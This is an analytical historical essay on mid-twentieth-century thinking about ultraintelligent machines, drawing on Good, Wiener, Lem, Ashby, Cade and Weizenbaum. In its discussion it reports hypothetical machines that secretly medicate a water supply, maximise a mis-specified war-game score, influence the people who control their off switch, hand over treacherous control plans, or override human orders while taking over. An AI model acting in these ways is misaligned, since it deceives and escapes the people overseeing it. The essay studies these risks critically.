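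Writers of the time worried mainly that governments faced problems too hard for them to solve, above all the risk of war, and that people were losing track of what humanity as a whole knew.

### A god from the machine

In his 1962 essay, Good expected the machines to make useful political and economic suggestions as well as scientific discoveries. The machines would have to be properly "motivated", and he knew that some people thought this impossible for something that feels neither pleasure nor pain. He replied that a homing missile already behaves as if it were motivated, and that perhaps machines could feel after all. If their suggestions were sensible, and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes", humanity would at last have "an effective deus ex machina". The phrase refers to the god whom Greek dramatists lowered onto the stage by crane to resolve a plot that the characters could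 not. Good used it again in 1965, when he predicted that people would probably build this god in their own image.

The machine could save people only if they took its advice. The remark about boxes is a joke, but it suggests that Good doubted people would take the advice on its merits.

He also admitted that the machines would need to give good advice to make up for problems they had caused. They would cause overpopulation by eliminating disease, and unemployment by designing highly efficient low-grade robots. These problems are not reasons to build the machine, because they arise only if someone builds it. Unemployment may not have needed an ultraintelligent remedy anyway. In the item printed directly after Good's essay, Oliver Selfridge suggested that being unemployed is a harder job than most and should pay accordingly. If the pay were high enough, he thought, people would willingly give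 up half of it to work.

That leaves medicine, information retrieval, and existing political and economic troubles. Disease had killed people throughout history without ending humanity. War between the nuclear powers could more plausibly have done so, and Good had a partial plan for preventing it. He thought there should eventually be only one of these "futuristic oracles", under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he suggested, the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, where they would "presumably decide to connect themselves together into a single machine". He called this a possible route to world government.

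The assumption behind "presumably" is weak. Two machines built by rival governments would merge only if they prioritized merging over the aims their builders had given them. The governments would also have to allow the connection, then hand the merged machine to the United Nations. Governments that trusted each other enough to do this would already have removed much of the danger that the machine was meant to remove. The conflict that Good wanted to prevent in this passage was also one between machines, so it could not happen until the machines existed.

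In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace", based on computerized cooperation between countries. The name presumably plays on push-button war, the fear that someone could destroy a country by pressing a button. Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, but countries could use computers to cooperate long before one existed. The proposal is therefore a better argument for using computers in diplomacy than for building an ultraintelligent machine.

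In the 1962 essay, Good conceded that he might be wrong and that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful", combining a modicum of intelligence with an immense memory. Such machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading methods. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though mostly without inspiration by the standards of gifted people. Good presented this outcome as a disappointment but did not suggest that humanity would die out as a result, which is hard to reconcile with his claim three years later that survival depended on the better machine.

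In 1965, Irving John Good closed by predicting that the intelligence explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", as quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. Nobody can be sure that a society they cannot imagine will be safer.

### The ignorance explosion

Good placed information retrieval beside medicine among the most pressing problems. Finding the right paper becomes harder as the literature grows. The engineer Julius Lukasiewicz called the wider problem the "ignorance explosion", a phrase he used as the title of a 1972 article and again in *The Ignorance Explosion* (Lukasiewicz, 1974). It refers to the shrinking share of total knowledge that any one person can grasp, as the total keeps growing while an individual's capacity to learn stays about the same.

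As knowledge grows, the share that one person can master shrinks quickly. Suppose a diligent person can master 1,000 units of knowledge in a lifetime, and that the total was 10,000 units in 1960 and doubles every fifteen years, as Price's journals did. In 1960 such a person can master 10 percent of the total. By 1975 the total is 20,000 units and the share is 5 percent. By 2020 the total is 160,000 units and the share is about 0.6 percent. Over those sixty years, the amount the person does not know grows from 9,000 units to 159,000.

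People usually cope by specializing. Ten specialists could have covered everything in 1960, if they avoided all overlap, and 160 could do so in 2020. But specialists also need to talk to one another, and when their number grows sixteenfold, the number of possible pairs grows more than 280-fold, from 45 to 12,720.

Lukasiewicz (1994) later included a chapter on the ignorance explosion in a book on Western society and modern technology. He began with human intellectual capacity and the growth of science, then discussed specialization and "the vanishing grasp", followed by new tools and techniques, and ended with "Superhumans and superscience".

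The arithmetic is right if its assumptions are, but it does not measure harm. It counts every unit of knowledge as separate and permanent, whereas a good theory often replaces many earlier results. A student who learns calculus does not need to memorise the areas that earlier mathematicians worked out one by one. People can also live safely among complicated things without knowing everything. Ignorance becomes dangerous when a decision requires more knowledge than any group of people can bring together in time. Such decisions may exist, but they cannot be identified from the falling percentage.

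### When science runs out of scientists

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem thought that civilization would run out of people to do the research, whereas Lukasiewicz was concerned with the limit on how much each person can absorb. Lem made his argument in *Summa Technologiae*, a non-fiction book about the future of technology published in Polish in 1964. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, calls its 600 pages rambling and notes that it received little attention and had no full English translation until 2014.

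Lem described science as a channel that carries information from nature to civilization. Any channel has a limited capacity, and people had widened this one by recruiting more scientists. But more scientists produce more information and more questions, so the channel needs widening again. Like Price, he thought the supply of people would stop this growth, but he calculated that at the then-current rate everyone on Earth would be a scientist in only about fifty years. He called the limit an "information barrier" or "megabyte bomb", and expected growth to start slowing within thirty to seventy years.

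Some of his numbers are inconsistent. He wrote that there were about 100,000 journals and that there would be a million by 2000. But he used the same doubling time for journals as Price, and at that rate the number would grow a little more than fivefold between 1964 and 2000, to about half a million. He also wrote that the number of scientists doubled every ten years. His date for a world made up entirely of scientists was fifty years away, which allows five doublings, so one person in 32 would already have had to be a scientist. Price's estimate of somewhat less than a century is easier to believe, though neither mistake affects the argument.

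A more interesting pair of figures concerns what the scientists achieve. According to Lem, the number of scientists doubles every ten years but the number of discoveries only every thirty. In thirty years there are therefore eight times as many scientists and twice as many discoveries, so each scientist accounts for a quarter as many as before. If S is the number of scientists and D the number of discoveries, this means that

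D is proportional to S^(1/3).

The formula assumes that only the number of scientists affects the number of discoveries. If it is roughly right, the problem is worse than a shortage of recruits, because each further doubling of discoveries would take eight times as many scientists.

Lem gave two reasons why slower science would be a disaster. The first is that nobody knows in advance which research will prove useful, so a civilization that must leave some of it undone may abandon exactly what it needs. He compared science to a lottery with a million tickets, a thousand of which win. Someone who buys all the tickets gets every prize, he wrote, but someone who buys half of them may get nothing. Half the tickets, picked at random, would contain about 500 winners, and the chance that they would contain none is less than one in 10³⁰⁰. His point is stronger if it rests on the fact that scientific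 discoveries are not interchangeable, since half the research might yield half the discoveries and still miss a vital one such as penicillin.

Lem's other reason concerns energy and comes closer to a threat to survival. A civilization needs knowledge to use a new source of energy, and it needs energy from the old source while it acquires that knowledge. Lem argued that if coal and oil had run out at the end of the nineteenth century, people would have been very unlikely to develop nuclear power in the middle of the twentieth. A civilization whose science slows down could therefore run out of one fuel before it has learned to use another. This danger is real, but avoiding it would take one particular line of research, and a government that saw the shortage coming could move scientists to it from other work.

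Lem imagined the whole situation as a game between civilization and nature, and described three outcomes.

1. In a win, the civilization finds a way to acquire knowledge without limit. An army of artificial scientists would not be enough, because their number cannot grow forever either. The civilization would need intelligence amplifiers that quickly leave human scientists behind, or something stranger, an "information farm" that extracts knowledge from nature without any brain, much as evolution stores useful information in genes.
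2. In a draw, it shuts itself off inside an artificial world and turns from nature's information to information that it produces itself. It goes on living and growing, but an outside observer can no longer see it.
3. In a defeat, it studies fewer and fewer subjects. Because the sciences depend on one another, neglect of one damages the rest. The society may have to limit births or choose people's professions for them, and may rise and fall for hundreds of years.

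Lem thought that a win or a draw in the game was impossible without cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Like Good, he considered a technology necessary, but for winning or drawing the game, not for survival. He said he was not predicting the fall of civilization, and even in a defeat people survive, in a poorer and less free society.

### An amplifier for intelligence

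Lem took the idea of an intelligence amplifier from the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) began with a complaint much like the later ones, that civilization was getting out of hand: "We have built a civilization beyond our understanding." Ashby thought it hopeless to look for a Napoleon or an Archimedes, as people first do in such trouble, because tests had found few people with an IQ over 150 and nobody over 200. He compared this to the Romans trying to solve their engineering problems by breeding stronger slaves. The steam engine was what worked, because it let a worker with a tenth of a horsepower in his muscles control a thousand. Ashby calculated that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio of 10,000 would give its user an IQ of a million.

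The IQ figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Modern tests fix the average at 100 and usually set the scale so that about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. An IQ of a million has no meaning on this scale. If scores follow a bell curve, fewer than one person in ten billion would reach 200, so we can infer little about the limits of the brain from the absence of such people.

Ashby's account of intelligence does not depend on them, however. He thought that producing ideas is easy and that intelligence consists in selecting the right one. A simple trigonometric equation with thirteen symbols, each drawn from a set of fifty, takes about 73 binary digits to write. He calculated that if the left and right turns of the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air are read as binary digits, they spell out that equation more than 100,000 times a second. They also spell out nonsense,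 which a mathematician, unlike the air, rejects.

A designer can therefore build a machine more intelligent than himself if he can build one that selects better than he does. Ashby used a telephone call to show how a small selection can bring about a much larger one. Suppose he hesitates between two plumbers, Brown and Green. Picking Green is a selection of one bit, the information in a single yes or no. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits.

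The example also shows a flaw in the measure, which counts how many possibilities someone excludes, even though this may have little to do with how hard they are to exclude. Any child who knows the alphabet can make the 15.6-bit selection, but a government may need far more intelligence to make the one-bit decision of whether to sign a treaty.

Ashby wanted to apply the method to social problems. People would specify the result, for example fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week, and at least £500 a year for every family. The machine, connected to the real economy, would disturb it until all the conditions held, then stop. He had already built a small device on this principle, the Homeostat, whose four interacting boxes tried settings from a random collection of about 300,000 until its needles were stable at the centre. If an economy needed a month to show the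 effect of each change, trying 300,000 changes would take 25,000 years, and real families would live through every failed attempt. Ashby said that building such a solver would be a formidable task and that he was concerned only with the principles.

Lem imagined a more modest IQ of 10,000 and concentrated on how to design the amplifier. If an engineer plans it completely, the plan seems to limit how intelligent it can be. To avoid this limit, Lem proposed treating the amplifier as a "black box", a device whose inputs and outputs people know but whose workings nobody understands. He gave the example of an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled animals that swim by beating tiny hairs. If they swallow powdered iron with their food, a magnetic field will influence their movements, and the experimenter has a working system made from parts he could not have designed. Similarly, a person can jump over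 a ditch without being able to write down the equations, because his brain handles the mechanics.

These examples show that people can use things they do not understand, but not how to obtain a black box with an IQ of 10,000. Brains acquired their abilities through billions of years of trial and error, and Lem admitted that a similar evolution of machines would probably take at least hundreds of thousands of years. He did not know how to begin or how to shorten the process, although he insisted that people were already "halfway there" because nature had shown that the task was possible. Without a much faster method, people would reach an information barrier thirty to seventy years away long before they had the amplifier.

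### Government by black box

Good had wanted machines to advise on politics and deal with overpopulation. Lem considered what might happen if a machine regulated an economy, and his main example was also overpopulation.

Suppose a black box is in charge of keeping the standard of living high, and it predicts a fall because the population is growing too fast. It receives information about a harmless chemical that reduces the number of days on which women can conceive. It decides to put the chemical in the drinking water and keep this secret so that people do not drink from wells and rivers instead. To prevent such actions, the designers could require it to publish its plans and give a human board the power to stop them. The board would step in here, but most cases would be less clear, and a board that intervened too often would leave the country with no effective regulation.

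Lem then described a case in which both safeguards fail. One medicine prevents tooth decay and another prevents baldness, but each causes a different genetic mutation as a side effect. Neither mutation affects fertility alone, but together they reduce it. The machine has no data on genes and detects only that the population grows more slowly where people use the tooth medicine. It reports this correlation to the board and promotes the medicine. The board's scientists test the medicine on animals and find no effect on fertility, because the animals are not also given the baldness medicine. The machine has reported all its findings and followed every rule, yet after some generations the birth rate falls for reasons that nobody has approved or understood. Lem suggested that people might even have to accept a short tail on every sixth child in exchange for prosperity.

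Lem more or less conceded that the case is far-fetched, but the problem extends well beyond fertility. People can veto a plan only if someone can explain what it will do. A black box, chosen because it works without anyone understanding it, does not provide that explanation, and a more capable one may find even more indirect routes to its goal. The machine would also have to learn its job by governing, and Lem thought it might lead the country through a series of terrible crises first. He thought all this refuted the idea of putting one supreme regulator in charge of society. He did not give up on amplifiers in science, where people can test an answer before relying on it.

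### Strengthening people instead

If people cannot check a machine's decisions, they could make the decisions themselves and use machines to help them decide better. Ashby's scheme did this in part, since people set the goal and the machine found the means. The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). People would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work that takes up so much of a researcher's day. He accepted that machines might one day do all of this alone, but expected the partnership to be useful until then.

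The engineer Douglas Engelbart also thought problems were becoming more complex and more urgent. In "Augmenting Human Intellect" (1962), he proposed to help people deal with them by improving their tools, language, methods and training together. Neither his plan nor Licklider's required a machine that could outthink its user.

These plans matter to Good's survival claim because the machine is necessary only if lesser tools are not enough. A defender of Good could reply that better tools would only delay the shortage of scientists. If the number of scientists must double every ten years, as in Lem's figures, a tool that makes each one ten times as productive replaces a little over three doublings, or 33 years of recruitment. A tool that makes each one a hundred times as productive replaces about 66 years. After that the shortage returns, and people still have to understand the answers.

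But the reply holds only if humanity needs discovery to keep accelerating, and none of the reasons given here establishes that. Price expected science to level off without supposing that people would die out. Lem came closest to identifying a need when he warned that fuel might run out before anyone found a replacement, but his remedy for the information barrier was a machine he did not know how to build. Good's strongest case was nuclear war, but a war could come in any year. Even if the machine arrived in 1978, as he guessed, people would first have to get through more than a decade of that danger without it.

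## Why was the machine expected to endanger humanity, and what safeguards were proposed?

In a 1974 passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces, Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival might depend on building an ultraintelligent machine early, or that the machine might take over and make the human race redundant. He doubted that "a merely intelligent man" could predict its impact.

Writers who expected machines to endanger humanity feared different things. The mathematician Norbert Wiener thought people would give machines the wrong purpose and realize it too late. I. J. Good came to worry about the motives of a machine more intelligent than the people in charge of it. Others expected people to cause the danger, either because rival governments would hand power to machines or because ordinary institutions would hand over decisions they ought to make themselves.

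### The wrong purpose, pursued too fast

Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and had launched cybernetics with his 1948 book *Cybernetics*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. He thought people who believed this also assumed they could step in at any time and change what the machine was doing.

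Wiener's main counterexample was Samuel's checkers program, which he said could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours, sometimes with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

The simplest game-playing machine scores moves by a fixed formula, and a learning machine revises that formula using past games. Wiener thought a more advanced machine might also choose how far back to look, since old games become less relevant as the theory of the game develops. He saw no particular level at which this progression would have to stop, although he expected the brain to stay ahead of machines at some level for a long time. With such programming, the designer no longer understands many of the steps by which the machine reaches its decisions.

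Norbert Wiener granted that people could perhaps eventually understand any machine they had built, but they might do so only after it had finished its task. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage equals the rate of production multiplied by the delay. At 100,000 surplus bottles a day, six months' delay leaves about 18 million bottles. A factory ten times as fast leaves 180 million, unless the owner also learns of the problem ten times as soon.

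An off switch does not solve this, because it cannot help an owner who doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared such an owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are.

Wiener's gravest example was a machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. It could not be trained on real wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity first. It would have to learn from a war game, whose rules might not match what the country wants. Suppose the rules award ten points for each enemy base destroyed and deduct one for each city lost at home. A plan that destroys five bases and loses no cities scores 50 points, while a plan that destroys twenty bases and loses all fifty of the country's cities scores 150. A machine that maximises the score will pick the second plan. Wiener called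 such a result "a nominal victory on points".

He had been making the point for a decade. In 1949 he wrote two drafts of an essay for *The New York Times*, but the editor rejected both. In the essay he predicted that machines would do whatever people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do", as Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new* reports. In both places he drew on "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory.

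The dangers Wiener described are worse in combination. Speed is welcome in a machine with the right purpose, and people can notice and correct a badly chosen purpose if the machine is slow. But a fast machine with the wrong purpose, working by methods that nobody has examined, can do all its harm before anyone objects. Wiener therefore wanted people's understanding of machines to keep pace with the machines' performance. Where this was impossible, he thought people should be "quite sure" that the purpose they gave a machine was the one they really desired.

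Wiener gave no method for making sure that a machine's purpose was the one its designers wanted. The designers of the war game could raise the penalty for losing a city, add penalties for poisoned farmland and the destruction of neutral countries, and still leave something out. Von Neumann had met the same difficulty, with much less at stake, when he considered how to define a triangle for a machine.

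### Samuel's reply

Samuel answered Wiener in *Science* that September. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that, apart from an occasional malfunction, only what someone has put in comes out. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from the programmer's by rules he specified. Samuel argued that to believe otherwise was to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

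This does not refute most of Wiener's argument. The bottle factory has no will and doesn't need one, because it does what its owner told it to do. Losing fifty cities in the war game is a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, because the loss follows by fixed rules from a scoring system that people wrote, although none of them wanted to lose the cities.

The phrase "put in" is also ambiguous, because Samuel put in the rule by which his program adjusted its weights but not the weights themselves. He could not have predicted its play without running it. In his 1962 essay, Good wrote that the "cliché" that computers do only what people program them to do had begun to wear thin. He mentioned a machine proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. For a triangle AOB with OA equal to OB, the school proof usually adds a line down the middle, while the machine's proof compares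 the triangle with its own mirror image, BOA. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the triangles are congruent and the angles at A and B are equal. Good thought some machine proofs were better than any the programmers would have found.

In *God and Golem, Inc*, a short book he finished in 1963, Wiener defined a learning system as one that adjusts its method to do better by some criterion of merit. In Samuel's program the criterion was winning at checkers, which people had chosen and the program could not change. Samuel was therefore right that the aim came from the programmer, and Wiener was right that the method did not. Hardly anything can go wrong when the aim is to win at checkers, because the rules define winning completely, but no set of rules defines national security in this way.

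Samuel's reply works better against another part of the article. Wiener had compared machines to slaves, whose owners want them to be both intelligent and subservient, and argued that nothing can be completely both. He wrote that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a slave's intelligence threatens his master because the slave has interests of his own before anyone buys him. A machine has only the aims that its makers give it, deliberately or by mistake, so the comparison assumes an independent will that Samuel said machines lack.

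In 1952 Wiener, too, wrote that the dangers of machines came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings" rather than from an independent will. Samuel (1981) quoted this with approval in comments on the earlier paper, and contrasted it with Wiener's later "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Samuel considered the later fears largely unjustified and complained that Wiener's followers blamed the computer for human failings.

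The lack of a disaster by 1981 is weak evidence about much more capable machines. Samuel himself explained that Wiener had felt safe in 1952 because he believed computers would always be far inferior to the brain, and that the gap had since narrowed considerably. Wiener's examples all concern human failings, and a fast machine increases the effect of those failings.

### Docile enough

Good had reached a similar view about purpose before Wiener's article appeared. In his 1959 lecture, right after describing a choice between a Utopia and extermination, he wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he set a different condition, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". James Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote Good's paragraph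 on the intelligence explosion usually omit this condition. *Good 1964*, by flyingpenguin, quotes Good's remark that it was curious how seldom the point came up outside science fiction.

The condition is circular if docility is what people need to secure, because they plan to learn from the machine how to keep it under control. They have reason to trust its advice only if it is already docile, in which case they don't need the advice to make this machine docile.

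Good's own Bayesian statistics can illustrate the problem. Suppose people think there is an even chance that the machine is docile, and they ask it for a control plan and receive one that looks excellent. A docile machine would produce such a plan, but so would a clever machine that was not docile, so the plan is no evidence either way and the chance of docility remains 50 percent.

The numbers improve if people can test the plan. Suppose that sound plans always pass and that the test catches 90 percent of treacherous ones. The chance that the machine is docile, given a plan that passes, is then

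0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 percent.

If the test catches only 20 percent, the same formula gives about 56 percent. Good's condition therefore makes sense when advice is hard to find but easy to check, as with the combination of a safe. A plan for controlling a machine cleverer than its controllers may not be easy to check, and a cleverer machine could hide more flaws in it.

Asking a docile machine how to keep it under control is also not circular if the machine can later lose its docility. It might be reliable when first switched on but change as it learned or redesigned itself, so people could ask it early for advice about later machines. Someone would still have to make the first machine docile without its help, and Good did not explain how in 1965.

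flyingpenguin objects to Good's whole way of speaking, which it likens to that of men who saw educated women as a dangerous challenge. The comparison has force only if the machine can feel or has interests that its makers ought to respect. Good left this possible, since he had suggested in 1962 that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all.

In 1982, I. J. Good returned to the problem, this time about ethics. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to settle the questions that the designer of an ethical machine would have to answer. According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good did not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it to solve the philosophical problems. This approach is circular, because people would be relying on the machine's ethical judgement before they knew whether it had any.

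### The switch and the motive

Some people had suggested keeping a hand on the power supply, so that they could switch the machine off if it tried to take over. In his 1970 paper, Good replied that this was not enough, because the machine could influence the people in charge. He concluded that people must keep an eye on the machine's "motivation", if possible, "just as we should with politicians".

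Wiener had doubted that the person at the switch would know when to turn the machine off. Good's objection holds even if that person knows, because they must also be willing to act and still have the authority to do so. Turning off a machine that gives valuable advice every day means losing that advice, and the machine may also advise on who should control the switch.

According to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004), Lewis Mumford, an American critic of technology, had already argued in 1964 that systems of central control used to depend on people, who sometimes disobey, and that automation had removed this weakness. He wanted people to be able to intervene again. His later example was the astronaut John Glenn, who took manual control of his spacecraft when its automatic system began to malfunction. Glenn succeeded because he noticed the fault in time and the capsule did not resist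 him, but Good worried about a machine that might resist human intervention.

Good's comparison with politicians is only partly helpful. Voters cannot read a politician's mind either, but they can look at the record, listen to rivals and wait for the next election. An ultraintelligent machine's good record may mean only that it has not yet had a reason to behave differently. Its rivals would have to be other machines, and Good wanted there to be only one. His advice identifies what people should watch, and his "if possible" suggests he knew this would be hard.

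Good also suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers. He argued that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. An association would cost almost nothing compared with the machine, which he had estimated would cost billions, so it would be worth having even if the machine were unlikely. He hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980, which would have been two years too late if the machine had arrived in 1978, as he had guessed in 1962.

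### A world with nobody in it

In the 1970 paper, Good also considered what would be lost if the safeguards failed. He imagined machines taking over and people becoming redundant and finally extinct. The society of machines would go on in a complex and interesting way, but if machines cannot be conscious, no one would be left to experience it. He called this "a zombie world" and gave it a utility of zero.

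He then compared it with societies in which most people lived in misery while a few lived in luxury. He judged the utility of such a society to be negative for as long as it stayed that way, so the zombie world, with a utility of zero, is preferable.

If a society has 90 people whose lives are each worth −2 and 10 whose lives are each worth +5, the total is −180 + 50, or −130, which is lower than an empty world's score of 0. This reasoning is valid if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare in it and the numbers are right.

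Both conditions are open to doubt. A life of −2 is worse than no life at all, and outside observers can easily misjudge whether a life is that bad. Many poor and oppressed people very much want to go on living, which is some evidence that their lives are worth more than zero to them. The sum also leaves out how a world comes about, so on Good's scale a planet that never had inhabitants scores the same as one whose inhabitants died against their will.

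A bigger problem is that Good compared the zombie world with the most miserable societies in history. Extinction could not undo their suffering, which is already over. He should have compared the zombie world with the future people would otherwise have had, because that is what the machines would replace. If that future has a positive total, the zombie world is worse, and the loss could be very large. Even a society at −130 may be worth continuing. If it stays there for one generation and then reaches +100 for each of the next ten, the total is +870.

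Good's argument does show that extinction is not the worst possible outcome, since permanent misery would be worse. It also assumes that the machines have no experiences. Their world might score far below zero if they could suffer, or well above it if they could enjoy their lives. Good offered the comparison tentatively and still wanted safeguards.

### Governments that cannot afford to wait

The writer C. Maxwell Cade believed competition between nations would put machines in power, whatever anyone thought of the danger. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces his five-step argument from 1966.

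1. Political leaders slowly realise that someone can build a machine with superhuman thinking ability, though only through a major national effort.
2. A nation that has paid for such a machine will want full use of it, including for major decisions of national policy.
3. If the government restricts the machine's data, its decisions will be poor. If it does not, it has in effect surrendered control of the nation.
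4. Any major nation led by a superior, unemotional intelligence will quickly rise to world domination, so sooner or later some nation will build one.
5. The others must then surrender control to "mechanical ministers" of their own or submit to nations that have done so. The process ends with the whole Earth under "a single supreme central authority".

The dilemma in the last step resembles a standard problem in game theory. In the table below, 4 is the best result for a country and 1 the worst, and the first number in each pair is for country A.

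| | B keeps human control | B hands control to a machine |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human control** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A hands control to a machine** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets a better result by handing over control, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 1. The same is true for B. Even sensible, well-meaning governments would therefore both end with 2, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had kept human control.

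Cade's third step is weaker than the rest. A government can give a machine all its data and still make the decisions itself, as a minister does after reading every report. Competition may make this arrangement hard to keep, because a rival that skips the human decision acts sooner, but that is an additional claim and depends on how much speed matters. A treaty might help if each side could check that the other was keeping it, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell whether a president had made a decision or merely signed it than to count missiles.

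The dilemma also depends on what leaders believe about their own machines. If they expected a machine to turn against the country that built it, the 4 and the 2 in the table would both fall below 1, and handing over control would be the worse choice in every case. Evidence of danger could therefore stop the race, but only if it convinced every government able to build the machine. If there were ten such governments, and each had a one in twenty chance of going ahead in any decade, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40 percent after one decade and 92 percent after five.

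Good had also predicted a single machine in charge of the world, but he expected the American and Russian machines to merge peacefully and serve the United Nations. Cade's scenario is easier to believe because each government has a motive for every move, whereas in Good's two rivals give up their greatest advantage. But Cade moved too quickly from domination to a single authority. Two countries with equally good machines might hold each other in check for a long time, and a country with nuclear weapons could resist a cleverer rival. D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus*, also from 1966, tells a similar story of superpower rivalry.

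### Judgements that people should keep

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a 1960s program that held typed conversations and could imitate a psychotherapist, had a worry about computers that did not depend on their becoming superhuman. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he did not deny that artificial intelligence was possible. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) summed it up as a book about the immorality of using computers for tasks that only humans ought to do.

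Weizenbaum gave the example of a psychiatric clinic, for which engineers could build a system that interviews patients who apply for help and produces their psychological profiles, with charts and commentary. He questioned whether anyone should delegate this work to a machine, however well the machine did it. He held that "there are some acts of thought that ought to be attempted only by humans" (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

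*The Limits of Computation* quotes his view that computers had "merely reinforced and amplified" older pressures towards a mechanistic image of human beings. People who already think of judgement as calculation will see no loss in letting a computer do it. The University of St Andrews' *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises one of his stories about where such thinking leads. Scientists who wanted to stop carpet bombing in Vietnam felt that moral grounds were not enough, so they treated the moral question as a technical one and proposed the widespread use of landmines instead.

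The obvious reply to Weizenbaum is that keeping human interviewers could harm patients. Suppose a human interviewer assesses 80 percent of them correctly and a machine 90 percent. Keeping the human then means a hundred more mistakes per thousand patients, and someone has to justify those mistakes to the people who suffer from them. Weizenbaum could answer that a patient in distress needs another person to understand and take responsibility for the decision, which a percentage does not measure. This is a strong argument for keeping human judges and psychiatrists, but a weak one for keeping humans to read X-rays.

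His principle therefore needs a way to tell which judgements belong to people, and defining them as the ones machines ought not to make only restates the principle. Responsibility offers at least a partial test. If someone must be able to give reasons to the person affected and answer for the result, a machine can supply information, but a person should decide. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg (1976) described the book as a mixture of "well-reasoned analysis and passionate pleading".

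Weizenbaum's safeguard is refusal, which a clinic can adopt immediately without solving any technical problem. It also keeps people in the habit of making decisions, which Good's switch and Cade's governments both depend on. But refusal is riskier for a government than for a clinic, which faces no threat of conquest by other clinics. In Cade's dilemma, a government that keeps making its own decisions may lose everything to a rival that hands them to a machine.

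### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good eventually accepted that rivalry would prevail. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote a playful one in the third person, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years.

Good later recalled that his 1965 monograph began by saying that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine. He had written that during the Cold War, and he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

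The reason is close to Cade's and does not depend on new discoveries about machines. It also undermines the safeguards Good had proposed. A government that fears losing the race will neither share the machine with its rivals, as control by the United Nations requires, nor wait for careful work on the machine's motives to be finished. The Cold War had been over for several years when he wrote this, so he evidently did not think the rivalry needed two hostile superpowers.

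Good now *thought* that people could not stop the machines from taking over, but he only *suspected* that extinction would follow. Competition explains why governments would build the machines too early and give them too much power. Whether people would then die out depends on what the machines are motivated to do, which the passage from the biography leaves open.

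## What did the novels and films of the period work out?

In his late biography, Good suspected that the machines would take over and that people would become extinct, but he did not describe how. Novelists and film-makers needed plots, so they had to fill in the steps. Several started from premises much like those of Good, Wiener and Cade, and worked out how a machine would gain power, whether anyone could stop it, and what would happen to people.

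### Obedient machines

In "With Folded Hands" (1947), the American writer Jack Williamson imagined machines that harm people by serving them. Their rule is "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". According to *AI Risk & Opportunity*, they interfere in every aspect of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The parts of the rule can conflict. If a man orders the machines to leave him alone, obeying would make him less safe, so they ignore the order and keep guarding him. Williamson published the story two years before Wiener drafted his rejected essay on the same danger.

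The American writer Isaac Asimov gave obedient machines a much happier ending in *The Last Question*. The story appeared in November 1956 and was his favourite, according to Inventaire's *The Last Question*. In 2061 a computer called Multivac already adjusts and corrects itself, because no human could do so quickly or well enough. It has just worked out how to run Earth on sunlight instead of coal and uranium. To settle a five-dollar bet, two drunken attendants ask it how to reverse the increase in entropy that will eventually leave the universe without usable energy. It replies that it has insufficient data. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask its successors the same question five more times and get the same reply.

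Those successors cure ageing, and the cure causes overpopulation, the side effect that Good predicted in 1962. The population doubles every ten years. One character estimates that people will fill a thousand galaxies in a century and a million in a thousand years. His first figure is right, since ten doublings make 1,024. His second is far too low, because a thousand years allows a hundred doublings, enough to fill about 10³⁰ galaxies. The hundred billion galaxies known to him and his friend would be full in about 365 years.

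Eventually humans play no part in making the computers, and each computer designs and builds a better successor. So Asimov described machines designing better machines two years before Good's lecture at IBM. But each computer spends a million years or more gathering data before it builds the next, so no intelligence explosion follows. As the stars go out, people fuse their minds with the last machine, one by one. It finds the answer when nobody is left to hear it, and demonstrates it by starting the universe again.

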